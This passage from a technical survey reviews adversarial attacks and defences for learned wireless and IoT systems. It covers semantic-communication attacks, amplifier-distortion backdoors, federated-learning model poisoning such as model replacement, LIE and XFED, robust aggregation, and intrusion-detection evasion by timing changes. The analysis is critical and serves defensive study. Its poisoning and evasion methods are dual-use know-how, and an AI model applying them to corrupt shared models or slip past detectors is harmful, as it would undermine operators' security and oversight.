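The comparison allocates resources fairly, and the researchers designed strong attacks against both systems. Their attack on the conventional link needed a third of the power of one that had learned by trial and error where to place noise.

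But the PSNR target of 15 dB favours the semantic link. A conventional picture is either intact or lost, so an attacker must break the code to do any damage, and this usually pushes the PSNR below the target. The semantic picture loses quality well before its PSNR falls to 15 dB. If its squared error grows in proportion to the attack power, reducing the PSNR to only 25 dB would take roughly a tenth of the power needed to reach 15 dB, or 0.011. The conventional link would still need about 0.0075, so most of the difference between the two links would disappear.

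The experiment also did not account for the conventional link's ability to detect its own failures. The attacker in the experiment could see the received noise, which a real attacker could not. This probably helps more against the conventional link, because the noise reveals which bits are already close to flipping. Semantic communication is meant to serve a task, but the researchers measured only the error in the pictures and the CSI, and did not test whether a classifier still recognised the objects.

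An experiment that kept the code and changed only the decoder had the opposite result. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, computed tiny perturbations against a learned decoder called ECCT and applied them to other decoders for the same LDPC code. In simulation, the share of messages that another learned decoder, CrossMPT, got wrong rose from 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 55. For a conventional decoder it rose only from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 10,000. (Random noise of the same size also raised CrossMPT's error rate more than fourfold, which is odd for noise at least 30 dB weaker than the signal.)

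Lei and colleagues did not design an attack against the conventional decoder, so it may have performed well only because the attack was meant for a different target. The two studies are compatible, since LDPC codes resist perturbations designed for neural networks but are vulnerable to those designed for LDPC codes. Neither study supports a general ranking of learned and conventional links.

### When the picture and the decision disagree

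Suppose the pump camera's picture arrives looking normal, but the AI service no longer detects the oil leak. The picture would pass a PSNR test even though the system has failed at its only task. *Will 6G be Semantic Communications?* (2024) therefore uses a classifier to check whether the meaning is preserved.

*Is Semantic Communications Secure?* (2022) reports an often-cited example with handwritten digits. The attacker perturbed each image before the encoder, using the gradient through the encoder, the decoder and the receiver's classifier. Accuracy fell to 11%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits, while the mean squared error was 0.09, which the paper describes as small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, however, this error corresponds to a PSNR of about 10.5 dB, worse than the 15 dB that counted as failure in the robustness experiment. People can still read a digit on a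 blotchy background, so the example mainly shows that PSNR is a poor measure of whether meaning is preserved.

This attack also provides little evidence about semantic transmission. The perturbation is already in the image when it reaches the encoder, so a conventional link could deliver it just as faithfully, and the classifier might make the same mistake.

Perturbing the transmitted signal is a better test. In *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications* (2023), an attack called SemAdv misled the classifier while distorting pictures about as much as jamming did. A bird in one picture was still recognisable after SemAdv, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) made the content hard to recognise, so a person would notice the PGD attack more easily. The attacker may not need access to the target model. *Boosting Physical Layer Black-Box Attacks with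 Semantic Adversaries in Semantic Communications* (2023) reports that perturbations computed on a surrogate model substantially reduced correct classifications with less effect on the images.

These attacks would be harder to carry out with real radios. According to *DeepGuard* (2025), most research on attacking joint source-channel coding uses numerical simulations, and an attacker who does not know the legitimate signal's strength at the receiver cannot easily choose the right power.

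Conversely, a picture can look poor and still lead to the right decision. Brightening every pixel of the pump picture by 18% of the full range would reduce its PSNR to 15 dB. This would count as a successful attack in the robustness experiment, but a classifier that ignores overall brightness would still find the leak.

Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Defend?*, found a similar split with text. They perturbed the encoder's output in a semantic communication system. A version that rebuilds sentences then got most of the words wrong, while a version that classifies sentences as positive or negative stayed close to its normal accuracy. The two versions were separately trained models, so the result does not show that one garbled message can still lead to a correct decision. It does mean that how much an attack damages reconstruction is a poor guide to how much it will affect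 a decision.

### Where adversarial training helps and harms

Slim and colleagues mainly wanted to find out where in the system to apply adversarial training. The system is a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It turns each word into 128 numbers (the embedding), processes them in an encoder, compresses the result to 16 numbers per word and transmits those.

Slim and colleagues attacked each of these three stages with PGD, changing each number by up to 0.3. They scored the rebuilt sentences with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches the original, with 1 as a perfect score. At an SNR of 9 dB on a channel without fading, the undefended system scored 0.96 under attacks on the 16 compressed numbers, 0.71 under attacks on the embedding and 0.10 under attacks on the encoder's output. The table shows how training on attacks at one stage changed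 the scores for speeches from the European Parliament.

| Stage attacked in training | No attack | Attack on the embedding | Attack on the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.086 | +0.149 | +0.615 |
| Encoder's output | −0.26 | −0.444 | +0.537 |

Training at the encoder's output raised the score against the matching attack from 0.10 to about 0.64, but made the system far worse against an attack one stage earlier. The loss was larger for speeches from the British Parliament, at 0.587. Training at the embedding worked better in these tests because it helped against both attacks and reduced performance less when there was no attack. Training on both at once kept most of the benefit and avoided much of the harm. Under fading, both the gains and the losses were much smaller.

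For the version that classifies sentences, three of the four defences produced models that gave every sentence the same label and were right about half the time, even without an attack. The fourth, training at the compressed stage, left a working classifier with an accuracy of 84 to 89%. Under an attack on the embedding, it was less accurate than the undefended model, by 5 to 11 percentage points on film reviews and about 31 on Yelp reviews.

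These results have two limitations. Each PGD step was larger than the whole budget, so every step pushed the values to the edge of the permitted range, and an attack with finer steps might find perturbations that the defended models handle less well. The attacker must also have compromised the transmitter's software, since none of the perturbations travelled over the air, and someone with that much access might find it easier to replace the sentence.

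### A defence with two encoders

*TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) defends image transmission at both ends of the link. Two encoders encode the same image in different ways, each using half of the available symbols. Before transmission, a small network removes the components that attacks would exploit most easily. The receiver gives more weight to whichever encoding seems more reliable and estimates the damage partly from how much the two differ. A *diffusion model*, a neural network trained to remove noise step by step, then cleans the result, taking more steps if the estimated damage is greater.

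The tests simulated the system on small pictures from 100 classes and measured both PSNR and the accuracy of a fixed classifier. One attack used 20 steps of PGD to change each colour value in the original picture by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Under this attack, the defence improved PSNR by up to 9.5 dB, about a ninefold reduction in squared error. It improved accuracy by up to 38 percentage points over an undefended system and up to 13 points over the best competing defence. Another attack sent a designed waveform over a fading channel at a PSR of −10 dB, measured at the transmitters. Under that attack, the defence improved PSNR by up to 10.8 dB.

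These figures are the largest gains at any SNR tested, and typical gains would be smaller. The competing system with adversarial training was trained only on attacks on the original picture, which put it at a disadvantage against attacks on the waveform. The receiver also had perfect information about the legitimate channel, which the pilot-injection attack on channel measurement would prevent.

Fallahreyhani and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on the individual parts of the defence to future work. An obvious target is the damage estimate. Perturbing the original picture affects both encoders, so an attacker could look for a change that shifts both descriptions in the same way. The receiver would then detect little disagreement and might clean the picture too lightly. Two transformer encoders would also be too demanding for a device like the pump sensor, so the defence is better suited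 to mains-powered cameras.

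## Poisoned training data, backdoors and federated learning

An evasion attacker has to reach the model every time it is used, whereas the damage from poisoning lasts until somebody retrains the model.

### Lost accuracy and hidden triggers

Some poisoning makes a model less accurate. In *label flipping*, the attacker swaps the labels of training examples, so the pump model might learn from readings that come from failing bearings but are labelled "healthy". An operator who tests the model on correctly labelled readings will see its accuracy fall, but won't learn why from the test.

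A backdoor leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary readings intact. Suppose the trigger is a brief pattern of vibration, and the backdoor makes the model label readings that contain it "healthy". If a share $q$ of the test readings contain the trigger and the backdoor works on a share $s$ of those, the measured accuracy drops by at most $qs$. The operator doesn't know the trigger, so the test readings don't include it and $q$ is zero. Accuracy then doesn't drop, even if the backdoor works every time and the operator tests many more ordinary readings.

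Label flipping requires control of the labels. *Clean-label poisoning*, one of the methods reviewed in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), is still possible when someone certifies them. The attacker slightly alters a correctly labelled example so that it still looks like its own class, but the network's internal features for it resemble those of an input from another class. Training then associates those features with the wrong label.

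### A trigger made from amplifier distortion

*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* simulates a backdoor in a classifier for modulation recognition, with a trigger that comes from the transmitter's power amplifier. An amplifier cannot output more than some maximum strength $A$, so it clips the peaks of a strong signal:

$$f(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } |s| < A \\ A\,e^{j\angle s} & \text{if } |s| \ge A. \end{cases}$$

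The attacker manipulates some of the training signals before they reach the amplifier. In each chosen OFDM symbol (here a block of 160 samples), the attacker strengthens the samples within 10% of the amplifier's limit until they just exceed it. The amplifier clips them, and this distortion is the trigger. The attacker also changes the labels of these samples to one target modulation, so the classifier learns to associate the distortion with that label. To use the backdoor later, the attacker transmits an estimate of the distortion at the same time as someone else's signal.

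At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 8 dB, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time with 5% of the symbols poisoned. Two earlier attacks needed to poison 12% and 15% for the same success rate. Accuracy on signals without the trigger stayed within about 2% of an unpoisoned classifier's. Three defences designed to find backdoors also failed:

| Defence | Sign of a backdoor | Result |
|---|---|---|
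| Neural Cleanse | One class needs a much smaller trigger than the others (an anomaly index above 2) | 0.92 to 1.13 for every class |
| STRIP | The predicted label hardly varies when the tester disturbs the input (low entropy) | Entropy of 1.81 with the trigger and 1.83 without |
| Activation clustering | The network's internal values form separate groups (a score above 0.4) | About 0.07 |

According to the paper, Neural Cleanse failed because an added pattern cannot imitate clipping. This explanation is doubtful because the simulated attacker activates the backdoor by adding a stored pattern to the signal. The researchers did not test *fine-pruning*, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs.

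A more serious problem is that the attacker has to relabel the poisoned samples, even though the paper argues for a physical attack because breaking into a stored dataset is often impractical. Relabelling might be possible if the receiver's owner uses labels reported by the transmitters and the attacker controls one of them. If the owner assigns the labels independently, changing them requires the same break-in that the physical trigger was meant to avoid. An attacker who can only transmit could instead add the distortion to genuine signals of the target modulation, so that the model learns to associate the two from correctly labelled samples. The experiment did not measure how well that would work.

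The results at low SNR are also hard to explain. A rough calculation from the simulation's settings gives the trigger less than a thousandth of the signal's power. At −8 dB the noise has six times the signal's power, yet the reported success rate is above 92%. A classifier should hardly be able to detect such a faint pattern in 160 samples, unless the attacker amplifies it.

A related attack places its trigger in the part of the signal that most influences the classifier. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, report success rates from 68.7% at −16 dB to 80.3% at 16 dB, again with relabelled samples. The attack's advantage over earlier ones was large in heavy noise and disappeared at 16 dB. They also report that Neural Cleanse and STRIP failed. However, their figures for these defences (0.92 to 1.13, and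 54% detection confidence) need an independent check because they are the same as for the amplifier attack, which used a different trigger and signal format.

### One round of federated learning

In federated learning, the poisoned material can come from any participating device. Suppose many factories train the bearing model together. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, describe a typical round, which has four steps:

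1. The server picks $S$ devices at random and sends them the current model's parameters, $\theta^t$.
2. Each device takes several training steps on its own readings and arrives at slightly different parameters, $\theta_m$.
3. Each device sends back the difference, $g_m = \theta_m - \theta^t$. This is its update.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{m} g_m.$$

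A compromised device can train normally on false data, or it can skip training and send arbitrary numbers as its update. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the second method, *model poisoning*, as the stronger attack because the update need not correspond to any real training.

Averaging makes this easy. An attacker who wants the shared model to become some other model $X$, perhaps one with a backdoor, can send

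$$g = S\,(X - \theta^t).$$

Dividing by $S$ leaves the change the attacker wanted, plus the honest updates, which are small late in training. This attack is called *model replacement*. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as especially dangerous because a few devices can plant a lasting backdoor while accuracy on clean inputs stays high. With 100 devices in a round, though, the malicious update is 100 times as large as the change it produces, so limiting the size of updates at the server would weaken the attack.

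### Mean, median, trimmed mean and Krum

*Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot control. The common rules work as follows, where $c$ is the largest number of malicious devices that the server expects:

- The **median** takes the middle value of each parameter separately.
- The **trimmed mean** drops the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
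- **Krum** compares whole updates. With $k$ devices, it adds up the distances from each update to its $k-c-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum averages several of the best.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and five devices send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20. The mean is −3.2, so one device has reversed the direction of training. The median is 1.0, which is also the average of the four honest updates.

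Now suppose the honest devices send differing updates of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, which have a median of 0.8. An attacker who submits 0.1 moves the median to 0.6, a quarter of the way to zero. The false update is only 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, while the honest update of 1.4 is 0.4 from its own, so a server looking for outliers would flag the device that sent 1.4.

| Rule (with $c=1$) | One extreme update (honest average 1.0) | One plausible update (honest average 0.8) |
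|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.2 | 0.66 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Every robust rule does worse than the plain mean in the last column. Krum does worst because the false update gives the honest device at 0.2 a close neighbour, and Krum then selects that device's update as the global update. If the honest updates had been as close together as in the first example, an attacker who stayed near them could hardly have moved the median.

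### Cover from honest differences

The differences between honest devices therefore determine how much harm an attacker can do without standing out. These differences are large on the Internet of Things (IoT), where one factory's pumps may move water while another's move slurry. Dang and colleagues list differences in sensor type, device quality and how often devices take part, all of which make honest updates vary more. They cite experiments in which Krum and the median became much less accurate once each device held a very uneven mix of classes. A rule that discards outliers can also do harm when there is no attacker. If only one factory has a certain type of pump, the rule may keep rejecting that factory's updates, so the shared model never learns about that pump.

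Servers can reduce the spread before they apply a robust rule. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for such experiments, includes *nearest-neighbour mixing*, which replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. In the example above, averaging each update with its three nearest neighbours would improve Krum's result from 0.2 to about 0.48 but lower the median from 0.6 to the same value.

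Differences between devices don't always help the attacker. Dang and colleagues also describe experiments in which some backdoors became less effective as the devices' data grew more varied. But honest and malicious updates also began to show similar signs of overfitting, which weakened defences that relied on those signs.

An attacker has to know roughly how large the spread is to exploit it. A well-known attack called LIE ("a little is enough") computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each parameter across the honest updates and submits $\mu - z\sigma$ or $\mu + z\sigma$, with $z$ small enough that the submitted value looks normal. On a radio network, the attacker might overhear the honest updates. *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes an attack that builds malicious updates from intercepted ones and needs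 no training data. Encrypting each device's transmissions would prevent the attacker from reading the updates it intercepts.

### Attackers that never communicate

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, remove the need to see other devices' updates. Each compromised device works alone and knows only its own data and the shared models that the server has sent it. It trains normally to get an honest update $g$, then submits

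$$g' = g - \kappa\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

This shrinks the update and, if $\kappa$ is large enough, reverses it. The device estimates a safe $\kappa$ from how much the shared model has changed in past rounds. For each parameter, it adds the median of those changes to four times their typical deviation from the median. These sums form a vector, and $\kappa$ is its norm.

Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets: four of images, one of shopping records, and one of movement readings from the phones of 30 people. The movement dataset is the closest to an IoT application. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the shared model lost when 20% of devices were malicious.

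| Aggregation | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Phone sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81.4 | 76.5 | 60.1 |
| Median | 12.2 | 26.1 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 | 15.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 | 10.5 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 | 56.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

FLAME, which removes updates that lie unusually far from the current model, was hardly better than no defence. XFED keeps its updates just inside the range that such a filter accepts, and every accepted update counts in full. The median and Multi-Krum have no such all-or-nothing threshold to exploit, and they limited the damage much better. Mouri and colleagues conclude that XFED bypasses eight defences, but "bypasses" describes its effect on FLAME better than its effect on the median. XFED was also not always the strongest attack. Against the median on photographs, two existing attacks caused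 larger losses, of 34.6 and 38.2 points.

*FLTrust* did best. Its server keeps a small, trusted "root" dataset (100 examples in these tests), computes its own update from it, and gives more weight to devices whose updates point in a similar direction. The operator of the pump model could collect 100 readings from its own test rig, so Mouri and colleagues' objection that federated learning is supposed to keep data off the server is weak in that case. The quality of the readings matters more, since accuracy on the shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the root dataset over-represented some classes. Xiao and colleagues also rely on a vetted root dataset, but use it to pull each update towards the trusted direction, which keeps some of what an unusual honest device has learned.

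In a system with a million participants, an attacker would have to compromise 200,000 devices to control a 20% share. Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could do this without the command server that usually exposes a botnet. Identical sensors with the same unpatched firmware would make it easier. But most of their experiments model a few dozen to 200 participants that all take part in every round, as in a partnership between companies or hospitals, and they acknowledge that breaking into many such organisations is extremely difficult. They also simulated 50,000 devices, with 1% taking part in each round. The losses were 14.4 points with the median and 68 with FLAME, a pattern much like that in the smaller experiments.

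### Two devices known to be honest

No rule that relies on the majority can work once most devices are malicious, because the attackers can agree on an update and make the honest devices look like the outliers. The server then needs some outside information, such as FLTrust's root dataset. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that at least two devices are known to be honest.

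Each update may contain millions of numbers, so EnCAgg finds the two directions in which the updates differ most and plots every update as a point in that plane. It then groups points that lie close together, using the distance between two known honest devices to decide what counts as close, and keeps the group around those devices. Honest devices with unusual data may fall just outside this group, so a small neural network generates artificial points along its edge. EnCAgg then groups the points again, and the artificial points can connect nearby outliers to the group. It discards the artificial points and averages the real updates that remain.

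The tests covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the news recommendation dataset MIND, with 10% and 60% of the devices malicious. Attackers could behave honestly in some rounds. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 devices under the LIE attack.

| Aggregation | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
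| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

On MIND, EnCAgg's ranking score (where 50 is guesswork) was 65.2 without an attack and between 62.9 and 64.0 with 60% malicious devices. These are strong results, but they depend on the known devices staying honest, because an attacker who took over one of them could steer the filter. With 20 devices and 60% malicious, only eight are honest, and the server has to know at least a quarter of those eight.

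FLTrust does far worse here than in the XFED study. On the same photographs, it lost 24 percentage points under the LIE attack with 10% malicious devices, while Mouri and colleagues measured a loss of 8.7 points with 20%. The two studies used different neural networks and numbers of devices, so either one's ranking of defences may not hold elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack in which the attacker knows the rule and the honest updates. The attacker keeps the malicious update close to the honest group in the plotted plane and puts the harmful change in directions that the plot does not show. Accuracy was still 97.5% with 10% malicious devices and 94.7% with 60%, probably because the plane always follows the largest differences. If many attackers make large changes in the same hidden direction, that direction becomes one of the two on the plot. The attack may also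 have been weak, since plain averaging still reached 73.1% accuracy against it with 60% malicious devices.

Attackers who alternate between good and bad behaviour are a particular problem for reputation-based defences. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025), designed for 5G and edge networks, keeps a record of each device's behaviour to distinguish a passing anomaly from a persistent attacker. A hijacked sensor could send legitimate updates until it had a good record, then start sending poisoned ones.

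### Hiding the updates from the server

All these rules require inspecting individual updates, but updates can reveal private data. Dang and colleagues describe attacks that reconstruct training examples from them. *Secure aggregation* prevents this by hiding each update from the server. In the usual method, which *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) outlines, pairs of devices agree on random masks that cancel in the sum. If two devices have updates of 1.0 and −20 and share the random number 7.3, the first can add it and send 8.3, while the second subtracts it and sends −27.3. The sum is still −19, but neither message reveals the device's update.

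The server in the first example would therefore see only the sum of the five updates, −16. It could compute the mean, −3.2, but not the median, and it could not tell which device was responsible. Unless they use more elaborate cryptography, the factories have to choose between a server that can read their updates and one that cannot filter them.

*PRoVeFL* (2026) uses several servers and *homomorphic encryption*, which allows computation on encrypted numbers. The servers apply a robust aggregation rule without decrypting any update, and the updates stay private unless all the servers collude. Adding servers does not increase the devices' work, but the scheme needs several servers that are unlikely to collude. Dang and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption greatly enlarges the data and makes most operations other than sums and products difficult, including the comparisons that medians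 and Krum depend on.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each device publishes a commitment to its update, which fixes the update's contents without revealing them. The server then proves that it compared the updates correctly, excluded those below a similarity threshold and averaged the rest. The proofs hide how many updates it rejected, so attackers can't use that number to judge how close they are to the threshold. Because such proofs require a lot of computation, the method uses a filtering rule that takes relatively little computation to prove. The server presumably still sees the updates in order to compare them. If so, the method protects against a server that filters or averages updates dishonestly, but not against one that inspects them for private information.

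A compromise that uses fewer resources is to mask the updates only within small groups. The server obtains one sum per group and takes the median of these sums, but some privacy is lost.

### Adding updates over the air

Radio can produce the same conflict by accident. Normally each device needs its own time or frequency to send its update. In *over-the-air aggregation*, all devices transmit at once, with the strength of each signal representing a number, and the waves add up on the way. If device $m$ divides its signal by its own channel $h_m$ in advance, the server receives

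$$y = \sum_m h_m\,\frac{g_m}{h_m} + n = \sum_m g_m + n.$$

With over-the-air aggregation, a thousand devices can report in the time that one would take, but the server receives only the sum of their updates, so it cannot filter out malicious ones. Dang and colleagues add that an attacker can bias the sum by transmitting with more power. According to *Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (2025), robust aggregation over the air remains a key challenge because the channel provides only sums.

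*Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (Sifaou and Li, 2022) divides the devices into random groups and gives each group its own time slot. The server receives one sum per group and applies a robust rule to the sums. A single attacker corrupts its whole group's sum. If a share $p$ of devices is malicious, a group of $n$ is clean, meaning it contains no attackers, with probability $(1-p)^n$. At 20% malicious, that is 64% for groups of two, 51% for groups of three and 41% for groups of four. The median needs a majority of clean groups, so groups of two are about the limit, and a thousand devices would need 500 slots instead of one. At 5% malicious, groups of ten would still be clean 60% of the time, so 100 slots would be enough.

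Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation*, keep all devices in one group and compute a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The algorithm starts with a guess $z$ and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average:

$$z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_m w_m g_m}{\sum_m w_m}, \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{\|g_m - z\|}.$$

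The actual method smooths the weights to avoid dividing by zero. Updates far from the guess get little weight, and both sums can be formed over the air. However, the server cannot see individual updates, so each device must compute its own weight, and a dishonest device could overstate it. Every repetition also needs another transmission from every device. *One-Bit Byzantine-Tolerant Distributed Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (2023) criticises both this method and grouping for the communication and computation they add to each round.

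*Robust Over-the-Air Computation with Type-Based Multiple Access* (Martinez-Gost, Pérez-Neira and Lagunas, 2025) assigns each possible value its own radio resource, such as a frequency, and each device sends a pulse on the one that matches its value. The server measures the power on each resource to obtain a histogram, from which it can compute a median without knowing which device sent which value. In simulation, this was much more accurate under attack than direct summing. With 16 possible values, though, every parameter needs 16 radio resources instead of one, and models have thousands or millions of parameters. A malicious device could also send several pulses, or one strong pulse that the server counts as many.

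## Attacks on IoT intrusion detection and network control software

Some learned models in a network take records as input rather than radio signals. An intrusion detector uses summaries of traffic, and the software that controls a mobile network uses records of load and signal quality. To make such a model err, an attacker has to change the recorded activity or edit the records directly. Anyone who controls a device can change its traffic, but this can only produce records that real traffic could generate. Editing the records directly allows almost any change but requires access to the operator's systems.

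### One malicious flow in feature space and problem space

Suppose malware on the pump sensor is probing other machines in the factory. A program called a flow exporter groups the packets between two machines into a *flow* and summarises it as a list of numbers. A classifier then uses only those numbers to label the flow benign or malicious.

*Feature space* contains every combination of numbers that the classifier could receive. *Problem space* contains what an attacker can actually send or write, which here means the packets that the malware can transmit. If $z$ is the traffic and $\phi$ the exporter, the classifier receives $\phi(z)$. A feature-space attack looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the classifier label $\phi(z)+\delta$ benign. To use that result, the attacker needs some other traffic $z'$ with

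$$\phi(z') = \phi(z) + \delta,$$

which must also follow the protocol and still do the malware's job. Such traffic may not exist.

| Entry in the flow record | Original flow | Feature-space attack | Same packets at half the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Packets sent | 10 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Packets received | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Packets per second, both ways | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |

The sensor cannot produce the record in the third column because no flow contains 10.4 packets, the other machine controls how many replies it sends, and 13.4 packets in 4 seconds do not make 9 per second. The record in the last column is possible, but the attack included no test of whether the classifier would label it benign. Slowing down can also defeat the attacker's purpose, since a flood meant to overload a server loses half its strength at half the speed, although a probe still works.

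Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort common flow features by how much control the attacker has. They class the duration and the number of packets and bytes sent as directly changeable, and the totals and rates calculated from these as indirectly changeable. They treat the packets and bytes received, the protocol and the port numbers as fixed. This is cautious, because malware can often provoke extra replies by sending extra requests and can usually choose its own source port.

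Some recent studies test attacks only in feature space. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers on two public datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, which contains IoT botnet traffic. Their evasion attack, which could change all 75 or 114 features independently, beat random changes of the same size in most settings. They acknowledge that the altered records might not be possible in real traffic.

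Two of Nassiri and colleagues' classifiers read 2,000 labelled examples each time they make a decision, so an attacker can also poison those examples. Ten examples with a trigger and a false "benign" label made one model accept 95.9% of malicious flows containing the trigger and the other 99.7%. When the attacker could only choose among genuine, correctly labelled flows, the poisoning did not systematically reduce accuracy, even when the attacker chose a fifth of the examples. An attack can therefore depend heavily on the freedom to invent data.

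### Evasion with packets that a device can send

The attack by Debicha and colleagues, called D2TC ("distance to target center"), changes only what a sender can control. The attacker has no access to the detector, its training data or its decisions, but uses public information to build a similar IoT network, records its traffic and trains a surrogate model. The attack then adjusts malicious traffic to resemble a chosen class, and relies on the altered traffic also fooling the real detector.

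The adjustments are simple. A device that normally sends a packet every second might wait 1.1 seconds, add one packet to a flow of ten, or pad a 500-byte packet to 520 bytes. Debicha and colleagues report that the attack evaded learned detectors, and that an additional classifier trained to recognise such traffic caught most of it. The attack's success depends on how closely the replica matches the target, and the researchers designed their set-up to make the match close. An outsider who guessed the wrong devices or detector features would probably do worse.

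The *phantom-state attack* needs no surrogate at all. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, exploit the fact that many industrial detectors count packets in fixed time windows. A window that starts at time $t$ and lasts $T$ contains the packets whose arrival times $t_i$ satisfy

$$t \le t_i < t+T.$$

Suppose a window ends at 10 seconds and the malware sends eight packets, one every 0.05 seconds from 9.60 to 9.95. The detector counts eight packets in that window and none in the next. If the malware delays the last four by 0.2 seconds, the detector counts four in each, although the packets themselves are unchanged. The attack delays packets this way only if the flow's timing already varies by that much, so that the delay does not stand out. It also adds a little randomness to the timing.

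Ennaji and colleagues studied an attack in which the attacker schedules their own packets and never queries the detector, but has to guess the length and starting point of its windows. They argue that guessing is feasible because common tools use only a few default lengths. They tested three types of classifier on two industrial datasets, ToN-IoT and CIC IIoT 2025. Detection got worse for flows with enough packets to redistribute and hardly changed for the others, so an intruder who needs only a packet or two gains little. Another attack, which repeatedly queried the detector, succeeded more often, but many operators limit or log such queries.

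Packets moved just across a boundary could also end up back on the original side, because delays on a busy radio network vary from packet to packet. A detector further along the path counts packets when they arrive, not when the malware sends them.

### Timing changes that disappear when saved

The attack framework PANDA does not quite reach problem space, although it appears to. Its target is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal traffic, and raises an alarm when it rebuilds something badly. PANDA turns 235 packets into a square image with one row per packet and one column per bit. The first 32 columns hold the time since the previous packet, and the others hold addresses, ports and packet length. Because the conversion is reversible, an attacker can alter the timing columns with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and turn the image back into packets.

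Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tried this on UQ-IoT, a dataset of traffic from smart televisions, cameras, speakers and similar devices. The altered images clearly changed the target's error. But when they saved the traffic as an ordinary packet file and read it back, the error returned almost to its original value. A packet file stores times in whole microseconds and in increasing order, which undid much of the perturbation.

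Much of the attack may also have been impossible to reproduce in real traffic because of the size of the perturbation. Each pixel stands for a bit, so its value in real traffic is 0 or 1. Bunzel and Siwakoti used steps of 0.5, which either change a pixel to 0.5 or leave it unchanged. A value of 0.5 does not correspond to any packet time.

This also affects the detection results. The first detector measures how much of the reconstruction error falls in the timing columns. It caught 99.7% of 39,058 attacked windows with two false alarms, but it worked on the images in memory, and a simple check for values other than 0 and 1 might have worked as well. It also caught only 28% of port scans and 24% of service scans involving one smart light bulb. The second detector read the saved traffic and caught 98.6% of 1,342 attacked windows, but the original intrusion detector would probably have caught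 most of them once the traffic had been saved. The attackers in these tests did not know about either detector, and an adaptive attack could target features other than timing.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What changes | Could a device send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by Nassiri and colleagues | The detector's output probabilities | Any number in the record | Not established |
| PANDA, tested by Bunzel and Siwakoti | The detector's type and inputs, samples of normal traffic | Timing bits | Yes, but saving the traffic removes most of the effect |
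| D2TC | Public information and a replica network | Timing, size and number of packets sent | Yes, by design |
| Phantom state | A guess at the detector's time windows | Timing of the attacker's own packets | Yes, if delays do not undo it |

An intruder may not need any of these methods if the detector was trained on another network. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) trained detectors on one public traffic collection and tested them on another. One version scored almost perfectly on its own network but missed 97% of the attacks on the other, even though nobody was trying to evade it. After they removed more of the features that can reveal the equipment rather than the behaviour, such as packet-length statistics, it missed 13%.

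They also compared XGBoost, a conventional method built from decision trees, with RoBERTa, a language model that received each record as text. The two tied on familiar traffic. On the new network, XGBoost led by 15 points of F1, a score that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, while RoBERTa flagged 78% of the harmless flows. Under an evasion attack of medium strength, RoBERTa led by about 17 points. An operator who chose a detector based only on evasion results could therefore get one that is nearly useless on their own traffic.

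### The two controllers of an Open RAN

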